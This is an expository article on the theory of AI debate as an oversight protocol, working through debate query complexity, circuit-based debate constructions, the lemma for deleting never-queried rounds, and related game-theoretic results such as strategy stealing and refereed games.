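Suppose the question is whether a string of 1,024 bits contains a 1. A verifier working alone may have to read all 1,024, because the only 1 could be in the last position it reads. In a debate, Prover 1, which argues for yes, writes down the position of a 1 as a ten-bit number. The verifier reads those ten bits and then the bit at that position, eleven in all. Prover 1 can name the position of a 1 if the string contains one, and otherwise any position it names holds a 0.

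### What counts as a query

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the verifier's effort in *queries*, each of which reads one bit. The *debate query complexity* of a function f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate decides f correctly on every input with a verifier that makes at most ℓ queries. This limit applies to every input and every transcript, including transcripts in which the debaters play badly. The verifier may choose each query based on the bits it has already read, and it needs no queries to work out anything that depends only on f.

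Without provers, the corresponding measure is *decision-tree depth*. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (Wellens, 2020) defines it as the number of adaptive queries the best algorithm needs on its worst input. The question about the 1,024 bits has a decision-tree depth of 1,024 but a debate query complexity of at most 11.

One of those eleven queries is to the input, and DQC counts it like the others. DQC doesn't count the length of the debate, so the number of rounds k can be as large as the designer likes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave length out because they want to measure how much human oversight a debate needs, and they treat the judge's time as scarce but not the provers' writing.

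An older result seems to do better. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a verifier can judge a debate on any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits, however long the input is. Drucker points out that the verifier then reads nothing from most of the debaters' messages, yet debate keeps essentially all its power.

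But the verifier in this result can read the whole input without using any queries, and its verdict may be wrong with some probability. It also uses coin tosses, roughly log n for an input of length n, to choose the addresses of the bits it reads. A verifier without coins has to get its addresses from somewhere else. In the example with the 1,024 bits, it got one from Prover 1, and reading that address took ten of the eleven queries.

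### Walking down a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two general methods for keeping the number of queries low. Both start from a *circuit* for f, which computes f through a series of two-input gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the largest number of gates on any path from an input bit to the output.

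The following circuit has nine input bits, size 8 and depth 4. Its longest path runs through gates 1, 2, 6 and 8.

```
gate 1 = x1 OR x2
gate 2 = gate 1 AND x3
gate 3 = x4 AND x5
gate 4 = x6 AND x7
gate 5 = x8 AND x9
gate 6 = gate 2 OR gate 3
gate 7 = gate 4 OR gate 5
gate 8 = gate 6 AND gate 7     (output)
```

In one method, the provers walk from a circuit's output gate back to an input bit. Prover 0 chooses which of the gate's two inputs to visit next at each AND gate, and Prover 1 chooses at each OR gate. Each choice takes one bit. When the provers reach an input bit, the verifier reads it and outputs it as the verdict.

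If f(x) = 0, the walk starts at a gate whose true value is 0, and Prover 0 can keep it on zeros. An AND gate with value 0 has at least one input that is 0, and Prover 0 goes there. An OR gate with value 0 has only zeros as inputs, so whichever input Prover 1 chooses is 0. The walk therefore ends at an input bit that is 0. If f(x) = 1, Prover 1 can keep the walk on ones in the same way, since an OR gate with value 1 has an input that is 1 and an AND gate with value 1 has only ones as inputs.

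On input x = 011011100, the circuit outputs 1. Prover 0 has to start with gate 6 or gate 7, and both are 1. If it picks gate 6, Prover 1 moves to gate 2, which is 1, rather than gate 3, which is 0. Prover 0 then picks gate 1, and Prover 1 picks x₂. The verifier reads the four choices and x₂, which is 1, so Prover 1 wins after five queries.

The verifier reads at most one bit per level of the circuit and one bit of the input, so

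DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this as their Theorem 5. They adapted the walk from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson. In that game, one player holds an input with f = 0, the other holds an input with f = 1, and they have to find a position where the inputs differ. The number of bits they must exchange equals the depth of the shallowest circuit for f. A debate has only one input, and the provers disagree about the value of f on it.

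The theorem is stated for circuits with any type of gate, but the proof works only for AND and OR. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so a prover cannot show that its output is 0 by picking one input. A designer can replace each exclusive-or gate with two levels of AND and OR gates, negating some of the input bits, but this doubles the depth. For example, a circuit of exclusive-or gates needs depth 10 to decide whether the number of ones among 1,024 bits is odd. After the replacement, the depth is 20 and the walk takes 21 queries, rather than the 11 given by the theorem as stated.

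### Pointing to an error

A circuit can be deep without being very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a circuit with n² gates and depth n. With n = 1,000, the walk could take 1,001 queries.

They therefore use a second method, in which Prover 0, now called Alice, writes out the whole computation, and Prover 1, called Bob, names one faulty step. They call it cross-examination, but *error-pointing* avoids confusion with the questioning of earlier copies. It works as follows:

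1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in order.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate.
3. The verifier reads this number, Alice's value for that gate and the values of the gate's two inputs. Each of these is either another of Alice's values or a bit of x.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value doesn't follow from the two inputs. He also wins if he named the output gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise, Alice wins.

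If f(x) = 0, Alice writes the true values. Each of them follows from its inputs and the output is 0, so Bob loses whichever gate he names. If f(x) = 1 and Alice writes 1 for the output gate, Bob names that gate. If she writes 0 instead, that value is false, so Bob evaluates the circuit and names the first gate where her value differs from the true one. The inputs of that gate are correct, so her value can't follow from them.

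Naming one of s gates takes log s bits (with logarithms to base 2, rounded up), and the verifier makes three more queries, so

DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3.

This result, Theorem 6, gives 23 queries instead of 1,001 for the circuit with a million gates and depth 1,000. It also holds for exclusive-or gates, because the verifier sees both inputs of the disputed gate. Checking whether 1,024 bits contain an odd number of ones takes 1,023 such gates and therefore 13 queries.

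Error-pointing requires at most d + 3 queries for a circuit of depth d, compared with d + 1 for the walk, because the circuit has at most 2ᵈ − 1 gates and d bits are enough to name one. However, it makes the debate longer, since Alice has to write a bit for every gate, while the walk needs only one bit per level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can accept the extra length because DQC does not measure it. They later apply the same method to the verifier's own computation to show that every problem debate can solve efficiently needs only O(log n) queries.

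Only Bob has to adapt. An honest Alice writes the same values whatever Bob does, but Bob has to see a mistake before he can point to it.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one prover reports a probability for each successive bit of a computation, and the other can object before the computation is complete. If the debate stops over one of these reports, the verifier judges only that claim, using an oracle whose answers are partly random, and the prover that was right about it wins.

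### Eight gates, six queries

The circuit above outputs 1 on the input x = 011011100, so Alice has to lie. Suppose she changes the value of gate 2 and then computes the values of the later gates from it.

| Gate | True value | Alice's value | Does it follow from its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, 0 OR 1 is 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No, 1 AND 1 is 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes, 0 AND 1 is 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes, 1 AND 1 is 1 |
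| 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes, 0 AND 0 is 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Yes, 0 OR 0 is 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Yes, 1 OR 0 is 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Yes, 0 AND 1 is 0 |

Three of her values are false, but Bob would lose if he named gate 6 or gate 8, because those values follow from other false ones, so he has to name gate 2. Gates 1 through 8 are coded in order from 000 to 111, so the code for gate 2 is 001.

The provers take turns writing single bits, so each also has to write something while the other is busy. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, solve the same problem by having one player emit dummy symbols while it listens to the other. Here, Alice writes her eight values as α₁ to α₈ while Bob writes zeros. Bob then writes his code as β₉, β₁₀ and β₁₁ while Alice writes zeros. The debate has eleven rounds and 22 bits, of which the verifier reads five, along with one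 bit of the input:

| Query | Bit read | Value | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β₉ | 0 | Bob means one of gates 1 to 4 |
| 2 | β₁₀ | 0 | He means gate 1 or 2 |
| 3 | β₁₁ | 1 | He means gate 2 |
| 4 | α₂ | 0 | Alice says gate 2 is 0 |
| 5 | α₁ | 1 | Alice says gate 1 is 1 |
| 6 | x₃ | 1 | The other input of gate 2 is 1 |

Since 1 AND 1 is 1, Alice's value for gate 2 is wrong and Bob wins. The verifier never reads α₈, Alice's claim about the output, and doesn't need to, because if she had written 1 there, Bob could have won by naming gate 8.

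If x₃ were 0, the circuit would output 0, and all of Alice's values would be true. Bob, now the dishonest one, might still name gate 2. The transcript would be identical to the one before, but Alice should win. Only the sixth query distinguishes the two cases, so a verifier that read only the transcript would get one of them wrong.

### How many positions can the verifier reach?

The verifier in this example makes six queries, but a different code from Bob would have sent it to different gates. Finding out which parts of a debate matter therefore requires considering every position the verifier might read in any run.

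Its first query always goes to the same position, because it has no coins to toss and has read nothing yet. The answer is 0 or 1, so there are at most two positions where it might look next. After two answers there are at most four possibilities, and so on. A verifier that makes at most ℓ queries can therefore reach at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1

different positions over all inputs and all transcripts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the set of these positions S and use the slightly rounder limit of 2^ℓ. The exact limit can't be improved in general, as *Classical-Quantum Separations in Certain Classes of Boolean Functions* (2020) shows with a function whose decision tree has a different variable at every branching point.

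A verifier that had to choose its ℓ queries in advance could reach only ℓ positions, whereas an adaptive verifier with six queries can in principle reach 63. The non-adaptive verifier also couldn't use Bob's code, because it couldn't follow the code to the gate he names.

In the eight-gate debate, it reaches only 20, because many branches lead to the same bits. Whatever Bob writes, for instance, the verifier's first three queries go to β₉, β₁₀ and β₁₁. The input and transcript together have 31 bits:

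| Bits | Number | Read in the run above | In S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's code, β₉ to β₁₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alice's gate values, α₁ to α₈ | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Input, x₁ to x₉ | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Bob's idle bits, β₁ to β₈ | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's idle bits, α₉ to α₁₁ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 6 | 20 |

### Unread or never queried?

In the run above, the verifier skips six of Alice's eight gate values and all eleven idle bits. It would have read any of the gate values if Bob had named a suitable gate, but it would not read an idle bit no matter what anyone wrote.

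Suppose a designer noticed that the verifier hadn't read α₄ and removed α₄ from the debate. Gate 7 depends on gate 4, so to check gate 7 the verifier would have to read x₆ and x₇ instead, which would take a seventh query. If the verifier accepted Alice's value for gate 7 unchecked, she could win by giving the true values for gates 1 to 6 and writing 0 for gates 7 and 8, since the only faulty gate would be gate 7. If the verifier ruled against her whenever it couldn't check a gate, Bob could always win by naming gate 7, even when Alice was honest.

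It might seem wasteful for Alice to write eight values when the verifier reads at most three of them. Bob could name a gate first, and Alice could then write only the values needed to check it. But she could then fit her answers to his choice. On the input 011011100, where the true output is 1, she could defend an output of 0 like this:

| Bob names | Alice writes | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 8 | Gate 6 is 0, gate 7 is 1, gate 8 is 0 | 0 AND 1 is 0 |
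| Gate 6 | Gate 2 is 0, gate 3 is 0, gate 6 is 0 | 0 OR 0 is 0 |
| Gate 2 | Gate 1 is 0, gate 2 is 0 | x₃ is 1, and 0 AND 1 is 0 |
| Gate 1 | Gate 1 is 1 | x₁ is 0, x₂ is 1, and 0 OR 1 is 1 |

She can give the true values for the other four gates. She passes every check, although no list of eight values would pass them all, because she says gate 1 is 0 when Bob asks about gate 2 and 1 when he asks about gate 1. When she has to write the whole list first, she must choose one value for gate 1. If she writes 1, gate 2 is faulty, and if she writes 0, gate 1 is. The values the verifier skips still help it, because they prevent Alice from changing her answers between questions.

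Guan and colleagues get the same effect with a single prover that keeps its long message instead of sending it. They rewind the prover before each question, so the question in effect goes to an earlier copy. They tested this on circuits that query an image classifier up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times and are robust to a small fraction of wrong answers. The verifier typically had to query the classifier fewer than 80 times. The method fails if the prover can store information somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase.

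A verifier can also keep the players uncertain about what it will check by making a secret choice. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026), a verifier with a fixed amount of memory simulates a machine that reads its input with several heads at once. At each step, one player reports what every head reads, but the verifier secretly follows one head and checks only the reports about it. Both players also propose the machine's next action, and the machine's state determines which proposal the verifier uses. The verifier therefore ignores much of what the players write, but the debate still needs those messages because the verifier would have used them after a different coin toss or in a different state.

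A *never-queried round* is one in which both bits lie outside S. The eight-gate debate has eleven bits that the verifier can never read, but it has no never-queried round because each of those bits shares its round with a gate value or a bit of Bob's code. Deleting a round to remove one of those bits would also delete a bit the verifier may need.

But suppose the designer adds a round between Alice's list and Bob's code in which each prover may write a one-bit comment, and the verifier's rule does not use this round. The verifier then makes the same queries with or without it, on every input and every transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues delete this kind of round, even though the gate Bob names under his strategy may depend on Alice's comment.

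## Why does deleting a never-queried round break later rounds, and how do provers repair them?

A debate about two input bits shows the problem. Let f(x) = x₁ AND x₂. Alice is again Prover 0, who argues for 0, and Bob is Prover 1, who argues for 1. The debate has two rounds, and in every message a 0 names x₁ and a 1 names x₂. The verifier never queries round one. It reads α₂, Alice's message in round two, then reads the input bit that α₂ names and outputs that bit as its verdict.

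This debate decides f correctly. If f(x) = 0, at least one input bit is 0, and Alice can name it. If f(x) = 1, both bits are 1, so Bob wins whichever one she names. The verifier makes two queries and can only query α₂, x₁ and x₂, so round one is never queried.

Suppose Alice uses the following strategy.

| Input | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | β₁, the bit Bob named in round one |
| 01 | 0 | 0, which names x₁ |
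| 10 | 0 | 1, which names x₂ |
| 11 | 0 | 0, though she loses anyway |

On input 00, Alice names whichever bit Bob named in round one. This odd rule wins because both bits are 0, so either answer is valid. The verifier never looks at β₁, but Alice's rule is a function A(x, α₁, β₁) that depends on it. If a designer deletes round one, α₁ and β₁ no longer exist, and Alice has no bit to copy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore call it "not directly obvious" that such a round can go, but their Lemma 3 shows that it can.

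### Simulating one message and assuming the other

The lemma starts from a valid debate for f with k rounds, in which the verifier makes at most ℓ queries. It states that f then also has a valid debate with at most ℓ queries and at most 2^ℓ rounds. (The printed version puts this limit on k, but it must mean the length of the new debate.)

The proof removes one never-queried round at a time. Let round i be the earliest such round, and let h be all the messages before it. The verifier keeps the same rule but looks for each later message one round earlier. The provers play rounds 1 to i − 1 as before, then skip to the old round i + 1. Later messages keep their old numbers here.

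If f(x) = 0, Alice is the honest prover, and she fills the gap like this:

1. She computes the message she would have sent, α* = A(x, h), and keeps it to herself.
2. She assumes that Bob replied with 0.
3. She sends αᵢ₊₁ = A(x, h, α*, 0). For the rest of the debate she follows her old strategy, always with α* and 0 in place of the missing round.

If f(x) = 1, Bob is honest. He makes his assumption before he computes anything, because Alice speaks first in every round:

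1. He assumes that Alice sent 0.
2. He computes his own reply, β* = B(x, h, 0), and keeps it to himself.
3. He waits for Alice's next real message and answers it with βᵢ₊₁ = B(x, h, 0, β*, αᵢ₊₁). He then continues in the same way.

Both provers see x and have unlimited computing power, so each can work out whether it is the honest one. The lemma specifies no strategy for the dishonest prover, because the honest prover must win against any strategy. Alice and Bob don't have to agree about what happened in the missing round. Alice imagines α* followed by 0, Bob imagines 0 followed by β*, and neither tells the other.

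The two-bit debate now has one round. On input 00, Alice computes α* = 0, assumes β₁ = 0, and names x₁. The verifier reads her message and then x₁, which is 0, so she wins. On 01 and 10, she names the same bit as before because her rules for those inputs never used β₁. On 11, Bob assumes α₁ was 0 and computes his reply, but his reply doesn't affect the outcome because the verifier reads a 1 whichever bit Alice names.

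Bob has more to do in the eight-gate debate on the input 011011100, where the true output is 1. The never-queried comment round is round 9, between Alice's gate values and Bob's three-bit code. Suppose Alice wrongly writes 0 for gates 2 and 7, which should both be 1, and then computes gates 6 and 8 from those false values. Bob can win by naming either gate 2, whose code is 001, or gate 7, whose code is 110. His strategy is to name gate 2 if Alice's comment was 0 and gate 7 if it was 1.

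Without round 9, Bob assumes that her comment was 0, works out what he would have commented, and sends 0, 0, 1. The verifier then makes the same six queries as in the earlier run, and Bob wins.

### Why any assumed value will do

If Alice was honest and filled the gap as described, inserting α* and 0 where round i used to be turns any finished run of the shortened debate into a full transcript of k rounds. Each of Alice's messages in it is the one her old strategy prescribes, so that strategy would have produced the same transcript against an opponent that sent 0 in round i. Her old strategy wins against every opponent, so the verdict on the full transcript is 0.

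The verifier never reads the two inserted bits, so it reads the same bits in the same order on both transcripts and outputs 0 on the shorter one as well. The same argument works for Bob with the roles swapped.

Alice can assume that Bob sent either bit in round i, even if he would certainly have sent 1, because her original strategy had to beat opponents that sent 0 as well as those that sent 1. If she assumes a 1 on input 00, she names x₂, which is also 0. Learning which bit she assumed doesn't help Bob, because in the original debate he knew what he had sent in round i and still couldn't beat her.

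A prover must use the arbitrary value only in place of the opponent's missing message. In the eight-gate debate, if Bob instead sent 0 wherever his rule had become undefined, his code would be 000, which names gate 1. Alice's value for gate 1 is correct, so he would lose.

He also has to assume the same comment for all three bits of his code. If he assumed 0 when sending the first bit and 1 when sending the other two, he would send 0, 1, 0. That is the code for gate 3, where Alice's value is again correct.

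Alice can't make up her own missing message either. Here is a complete strategy for the two-bit debate on input 01, where only x₁ is 0:

| Position | Alice's next move |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| After α₁ = 0, β₁ = 0 | Name x₁ |
| After α₁ = 0, β₁ = 1 | Name x₁ |
| After α₁ = 1, β₁ = 0 | Name x₂ |
| After α₁ = 1, β₁ = 1 | Name x₂ |

This strategy always wins, because Alice opens with 0 and never reaches the last two positions. If she filled the gap by assuming she had sent 1, she would name x₂, which is 1, and lose a debate she could have won. A winning strategy works against every move the opponent might make, but it may give bad moves for positions that the prover's own moves avoid. The honest prover therefore has to compute its own message but may assume its opponent's.

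*Bilateral Treewidth for QBF* (2026) avoids this problem by defining each move in a strategy as a function of the opponent's earlier moves only. This is enough because a player can always reconstruct its own moves from those. Alice then has no message of her own to simulate and only has to substitute 0 for Bob's.

### Repeating the deletion

After one deletion, both provers again have strategies that win whenever they are honest, so the same argument applies to the shorter debate. The set S of positions the verifier can reach stays the same apart from renumbering. The designer can therefore keep deleting rounds until every remaining round contains at least one position in S. Since S has at most 2^ℓ positions and each position belongs to only one round, at most 2^ℓ rounds remain.

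With three queries, for example, the verifier can reach at most seven positions, so in a debate of 100 rounds, at least 93 are never queried and the designer can delete them all. If these include the first 40, Alice simulates those rounds before she sends anything. She computes α₁, assumes a reply of 0, uses both to compute α₂, assumes another 0, and so on. A deleted round at the end needs no repair, since no later message depends on it.

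The limit of 2^ℓ rounds can be higher than necessary, because some of the positions in S are input bits. If f depends on all n bits of its input, the verifier must be able to reach every one of them. It can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions, so at most 2^ℓ − 1 − n are left for messages, and at most that many rounds remain. In the two-bit debate, ℓ = 2 and n = 2, so the limit of 2^ℓ allows four rounds, while the tighter limit allows 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The original debate had two rounds, and the procedure leaves one.

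### The same fact in quantifiers

Written with quantifiers, the two-bit debate on an input with f(x) = 0 satisfies

∃α₁ ∀β₁ ∃α₂ ∀β₂ : the bit named by α₂ is 0.

Only α₂ occurs in the statement after the colon. A quantifier over a variable that doesn't occur in the rest of a formula has no effect. For example, "there is a bit α₁ such that x₁ = 0" and "for every bit β₁, x₁ = 0" both mean x₁ = 0. So we can drop the first two quantifiers and keep ∃α₂ ∀β₂.

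The general case is no harder. Let ψ be the part of the formula that follows the two quantifiers of round i. If the verifier's function V doesn't depend on αᵢ or βᵢ, then neither does ψ, and so

∃αᵢ ∀βᵢ ψ ⟺ ψ and ∀αᵢ ∃βᵢ ψ ⟺ ψ.

The left equivalence covers inputs where f(x) = 0 and the right one covers inputs where f(x) = 1, so both conditions for a valid debate still hold after the deletion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that debate query complexity depends only on whether some verifier meets these two conditions. The two equivalences are therefore enough to prove Lemma 3, and the proof is much shorter than the argument with strategies.

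The assumed 0 is still present, though easy to miss, in the step from "ψ holds for every βᵢ" to "ψ holds", which works because βᵢ can take at least one value. A winning strategy for ∀β₁ ∃α₂ is a function s that gives α₂ = s(β₁). Evaluating s at 0 gives the single bit s(0), which is a winning strategy for ∃α₂ alone.

Computer scientists who write programs to solve such formulas face the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Computing Resolution-Path Dependencies in Linear Time* (2012), it is safe to treat each variable as depending on all the variables to its left, but this can produce many "spurious dependencies". Alice's rule for input 00 contains one, since α₂ depends on β₁ unnecessarily. Identifying exactly which dependencies are real is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as deciding the formula. A never-queried round is an easy special case, because the designer can find S from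 the verifier's rule without considering how anyone would play.

Dropping an unused variable is safe only if later players can see all earlier moves. *Generalized quantifiers in Dependence Logic* (Engström, 2011) shows that adding an unused variable can make a false sentence about hidden moves true, because that variable can carry a signal.

### What the deletion breaks

Round one of the two-bit debate can end in four ways. The verifier ignores that round, so the rest of the game tree, and therefore its value, is the same after each outcome. On input 01 that value is 0, because Alice can always name x₁. Bob picks the larger value and Alice the smaller, but these choices make no difference when all the values are equal, so deleting a never-queried round can't change the value of the debate on any input. The prover that could win before can still win, though its original strategy may no longer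 make sense.

Leaving α₁ aside, Alice has four possible rules for α₂. On input 01 they lead to these winners:

| Alice's rule | If β₁ = 0 | If β₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always name x₁ | Alice | Alice |
| Always name x₂ | Bob | Bob |
| Name the bit Bob named | Alice | Bob |
| Name the other bit | Bob | Alice |

After the deletion, only the rules in the top two rows still make sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that the new debate has a more restricted set of strategies. This restriction doesn't hurt the honest prover, because a rule that uses β₁ and wins in both columns becomes a winning rule without β₁ once Alice fixes β₁ at 0. For example, on input 00, where all four rules win, "name the bit Bob named" becomes "always name x₁".

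By a stricter standard, which compares games by their *reduced normal form*, the deletion does change the game. The reduced normal form is the table of outcomes for every pair of strategies, after merging any strategies that always lead to the same outcomes. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) describes Thompson's theorem that two finite games have the same reduced normal form exactly when a series of four kinds of transformation, including the "addition of a superfluous move", turns one into the other. Bob has two different columns in the table above but only one in the shortened debate, so by this standard an idle round that both provers can see is not superfluous, even though it doesn't affect who can win.

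Since the value stays the same, a prover with unlimited computing power could ignore its old strategy and compute a new one by working backwards from the verdicts. The repair in Lemma 3 avoids searching the whole game tree, because the honest prover runs its old strategy one extra time for each deleted round and otherwise plays as before.

### When only one bit of a round is idle

The remaining round in the two-bit debate still contains an idle bit. The verifier reads α₂ but never β₂, so Lemma 3 doesn't delete the round.

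The method would also work for a single bit. Suppose βᵢ is never queried but αᵢ may be. If Alice is honest, she sends αᵢ, assumes Bob answered 0, and then sends αᵢ₊₁. If Bob is honest, he computes βᵢ but does not send it. If αᵢ is the bit that is never queried, their roles are swapped. The proof is the same as before, but Alice or Bob now sends two bits in a row, and the model requires them to take turns.

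The idle bits that remain after Lemma 3 are therefore filler. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that allowing longer messages would shorten the transcript by at most a factor of two, since every remaining round has at least one bit that the verifier may query. The eight-gate debate reaches this limit once its comment round is removed, because half of its remaining bits are idle. With longer messages, Alice would send her eight values at once and Bob would reply with his three-bit code.

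A designer who wants to keep the alternation might try to save rounds by moving useful bits into idle slots. This is riskier than deleting idle bits because it changes what a prover knows when it speaks. If Bob had to send his code during rounds 1 to 3, Alice could again fit her remaining values to his choice.

Rounds 6 to 8 would work, though. By the time Bob sends the first bit of his code, he has seen six of Alice's values. If one of them is wrong, he knows which gate to name. If they are all right, he will have to name gate 7 or gate 8, whose codes are 110 and 111, so he can send two 1s before he sees her last value. The debate then takes eight rounds instead of eleven, but Lemma 3 doesn't justify this, so the designer has to check separately that Bob always knows each bit by the time he has to send it.

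### Stealing a strategy in Hex

Game theorists have long used imagined moves in their proofs. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with stones of their own colour. A full board always has exactly one winner. As Hamkins and Leonessi (2022) explain in *Infinite Hex is a draw*, one player must therefore have a winning strategy, and an argument by John Nash shows that it is the first player.

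*Strategy stealing* is an argument that the second player can't have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could then imagine that the opponent had already placed a stone, and follow that strategy with the colours swapped and the board reflected. If the opponent later plays on the imaginary stone's cell, the first player imagines another stone elsewhere. The first player would then win too, which is a contradiction because both players can't have a winning strategy.

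The first player in Hex and the honest prover in a shortened debate both answer a move that their opponent never made. In Hex, that move could affect the result. The stolen strategy wins on a board with one more enemy stone than there really is, so the proof also has to show that the strategy wins without that stone. The strategy does because Hex is *monotone*, meaning that additional stones of a player's colour can only help that player (Selinger 2021, *On the combinatorial value of Hex positions*). A shortened debate doesn't need this property because the assumed bit doesn't affect the verdict.

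*On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) presents the argument the other way round. The first player places a stone at random and then pretends it isn't there. The paper lists two conditions: an extra move must never hurt, and the game must be symmetric, so that one player can use the other's strategy. The honest prover in a debate doesn't need symmetry, because it continues with its own strategy.

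In the game of Chomp, the extra move has no effect on the position after the next move, much like an idle round. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, describe the game using a chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. Players take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything that remains below it and to its left, and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom left square and the opponent has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the bottom left square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it and won.

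The extra move in Chomp still changes whose turn it is, so the first player gains by making the opponent's winning reply a turn earlier. Deleting a round of a debate doesn't change the turn order, because each prover loses one message and Bob still replies to Alice.

Strategy stealing proves that the first player has a winning strategy but doesn't construct one. Selinger notes that nobody knows a winning strategy for Hex on boards of 11 by 11 cells or more. Bodwin and Grossman show that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in a broad class of games to which the Hex argument applies, even when the game can't end in a draw.

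They also give a simpler example, which takes any two-player game that can't end in a draw and adds an opening move in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can always win this new game, but choosing the right side requires working out who wins the original game.

The step that turns one strategy into another is as explicit in Hex as in Lemma 3. The first player could use it to derive every move from a winning strategy for the second player, but no such winning strategy exists. In a valid debate, the honest prover does have a winning strategy, and the repair turns it into one for the shorter debate.

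## When does the repair fail?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that never-queried rounds can go, but only for one kind of debate. Their proof uses four of its features:

1. Both provers see the input and every message, and they forget nothing.
2. The honest prover's strategy wins against every possible opponent.
3. The message that the honest prover assumes is one its opponent could have sent.
4. The honest prover can work out its own missing message without writing it in the transcript.

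They don't examine what happens when one of these is missing. The small games below do, but they are illustrations rather than published results.

### A secret between teammates

Ann and Amy play on the same side. The verifier tosses a coin and shows the result only to Ann. Ann may send Amy one bit, and Amy then has to say how the coin landed. The verifier compares Amy's answer with the coin and never reads Ann's message.

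If Ann reports how the coin landed and Amy repeats it, they win every time. If a designer deletes Ann's message because the verifier never reads it, Amy has to guess, and they win half the time. With ten coins and ten deleted messages, they would win one time in 1,024.

Neither part of the repair helps Amy. She can't simulate Ann's message without seeing the coin, and she can't assume that Ann sent 0 because her strategy wins only if Ann tells her the truth. An honest prover can make that assumption about its opponent because its strategy already had to beat an opponent that sent 0. Engström's result about unused variables in formulas with hidden moves describes the same effect, with Ann's message as the signal.

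A lone player with a perfect memory has the same problem if the missing message came from the verifier. Suppose Bob privately gives the verifier a bit, the verifier shows it to Alice, and Alice replies with a comment that the verifier ignores. She then wins if she names Bob's bit. A designer might delete the round with the comment because the verifier doesn't use it, but then Alice would never learn the bit. She can't just assume it was 0, because the verifier will compare her answer with Bob's actual bit.

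The repair doesn't fail just because an opponent has private information. Bob may know something that Alice doesn't, and he may reveal it in a message that the verifier never reads. But Alice's strategy also has to beat a Bob who sends 0 regardless of what he knows, so she can assume that the message was 0.

When provers cooperate, deleting a message the verifier never reads can also hurt a dishonest side. In the map-colouring puzzle, two separated provers could pass the verifier's check without a valid colouring if the first sent the second a note with its country and colour. The verifier doesn't read the note, but deleting it gives the verifier a chance to catch them. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) makes the general point that cooperating provers who can all see every message are no better than a single prover.

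Teammates can even gain from a link that carries no message. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, describes provers that may coordinate their answers in any way that doesn't reveal one prover's question to the other. For example, each answer on its own might be a fair coin toss, while the two answers differ exactly when both questions were 1. Provers without a link can't always do this. A verifier that asks each of two provers one question can check every problem in NEXP if the provers are fully separated, but only those in PSPACE if they can coordinate in this way.

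### Forgetting

A prover that forgets is in much the same position as Amy, since its earlier self knew something that its present self needs. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that it can affect AI systems, because developers can run several copies of one agent, and one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. They give the example of an agent that developers test in a simulation, which later has to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test.

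The opposite, *perfect recall*, means that a player remembers everything it has done and seen. A team can lack perfect recall even if each of its members has it. Zanuttini and Ventos treat this case separately in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*. Ann and Amy are such a team, since neither forgets anything but Amy never knew how the coin landed.

### Refereed games

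Complexity theorists have studied competing provers with private messages as *refereed games*. The verifier, or referee, may toss coins and talks to each prover privately, but it can pass parts of one prover's conversation on to the other.

Private messages make it harder to find out who can win. In a public debate, one can work backwards from the verdicts because the player to move always knows its position. A player in a refereed game may be unable to tell several positions apart, and then has to make the same move in all of them. When Alice has to name Bob's hidden bit, one of her two answers wins, but she doesn't know which. Her best strategy is to toss a coin, and players in these games generally need random strategies for the same reason.

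Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that computes the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, provided that the players have perfect recall. The tree of a game with polynomially many moves can be exponentially large, so the algorithm can take exponential time. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard even when the input is the whole tree, and the best strategy may require irrational probabilities.

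*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys which problems such games can decide. *EXP* is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and *coNEXP* is NEXP with the yes and no answers swapped.

| Messages and memory | Rounds | Problems the game can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public messages | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Private messages, both provers remember everything | One | PSPACE |
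| Private messages, both provers remember everything | Polynomially many | EXP |
| Private messages, only the prover arguing for yes forgets | Polynomially many | NEXP |
| Private messages, only the prover arguing for no forgets | Polynomially many | coNEXP |

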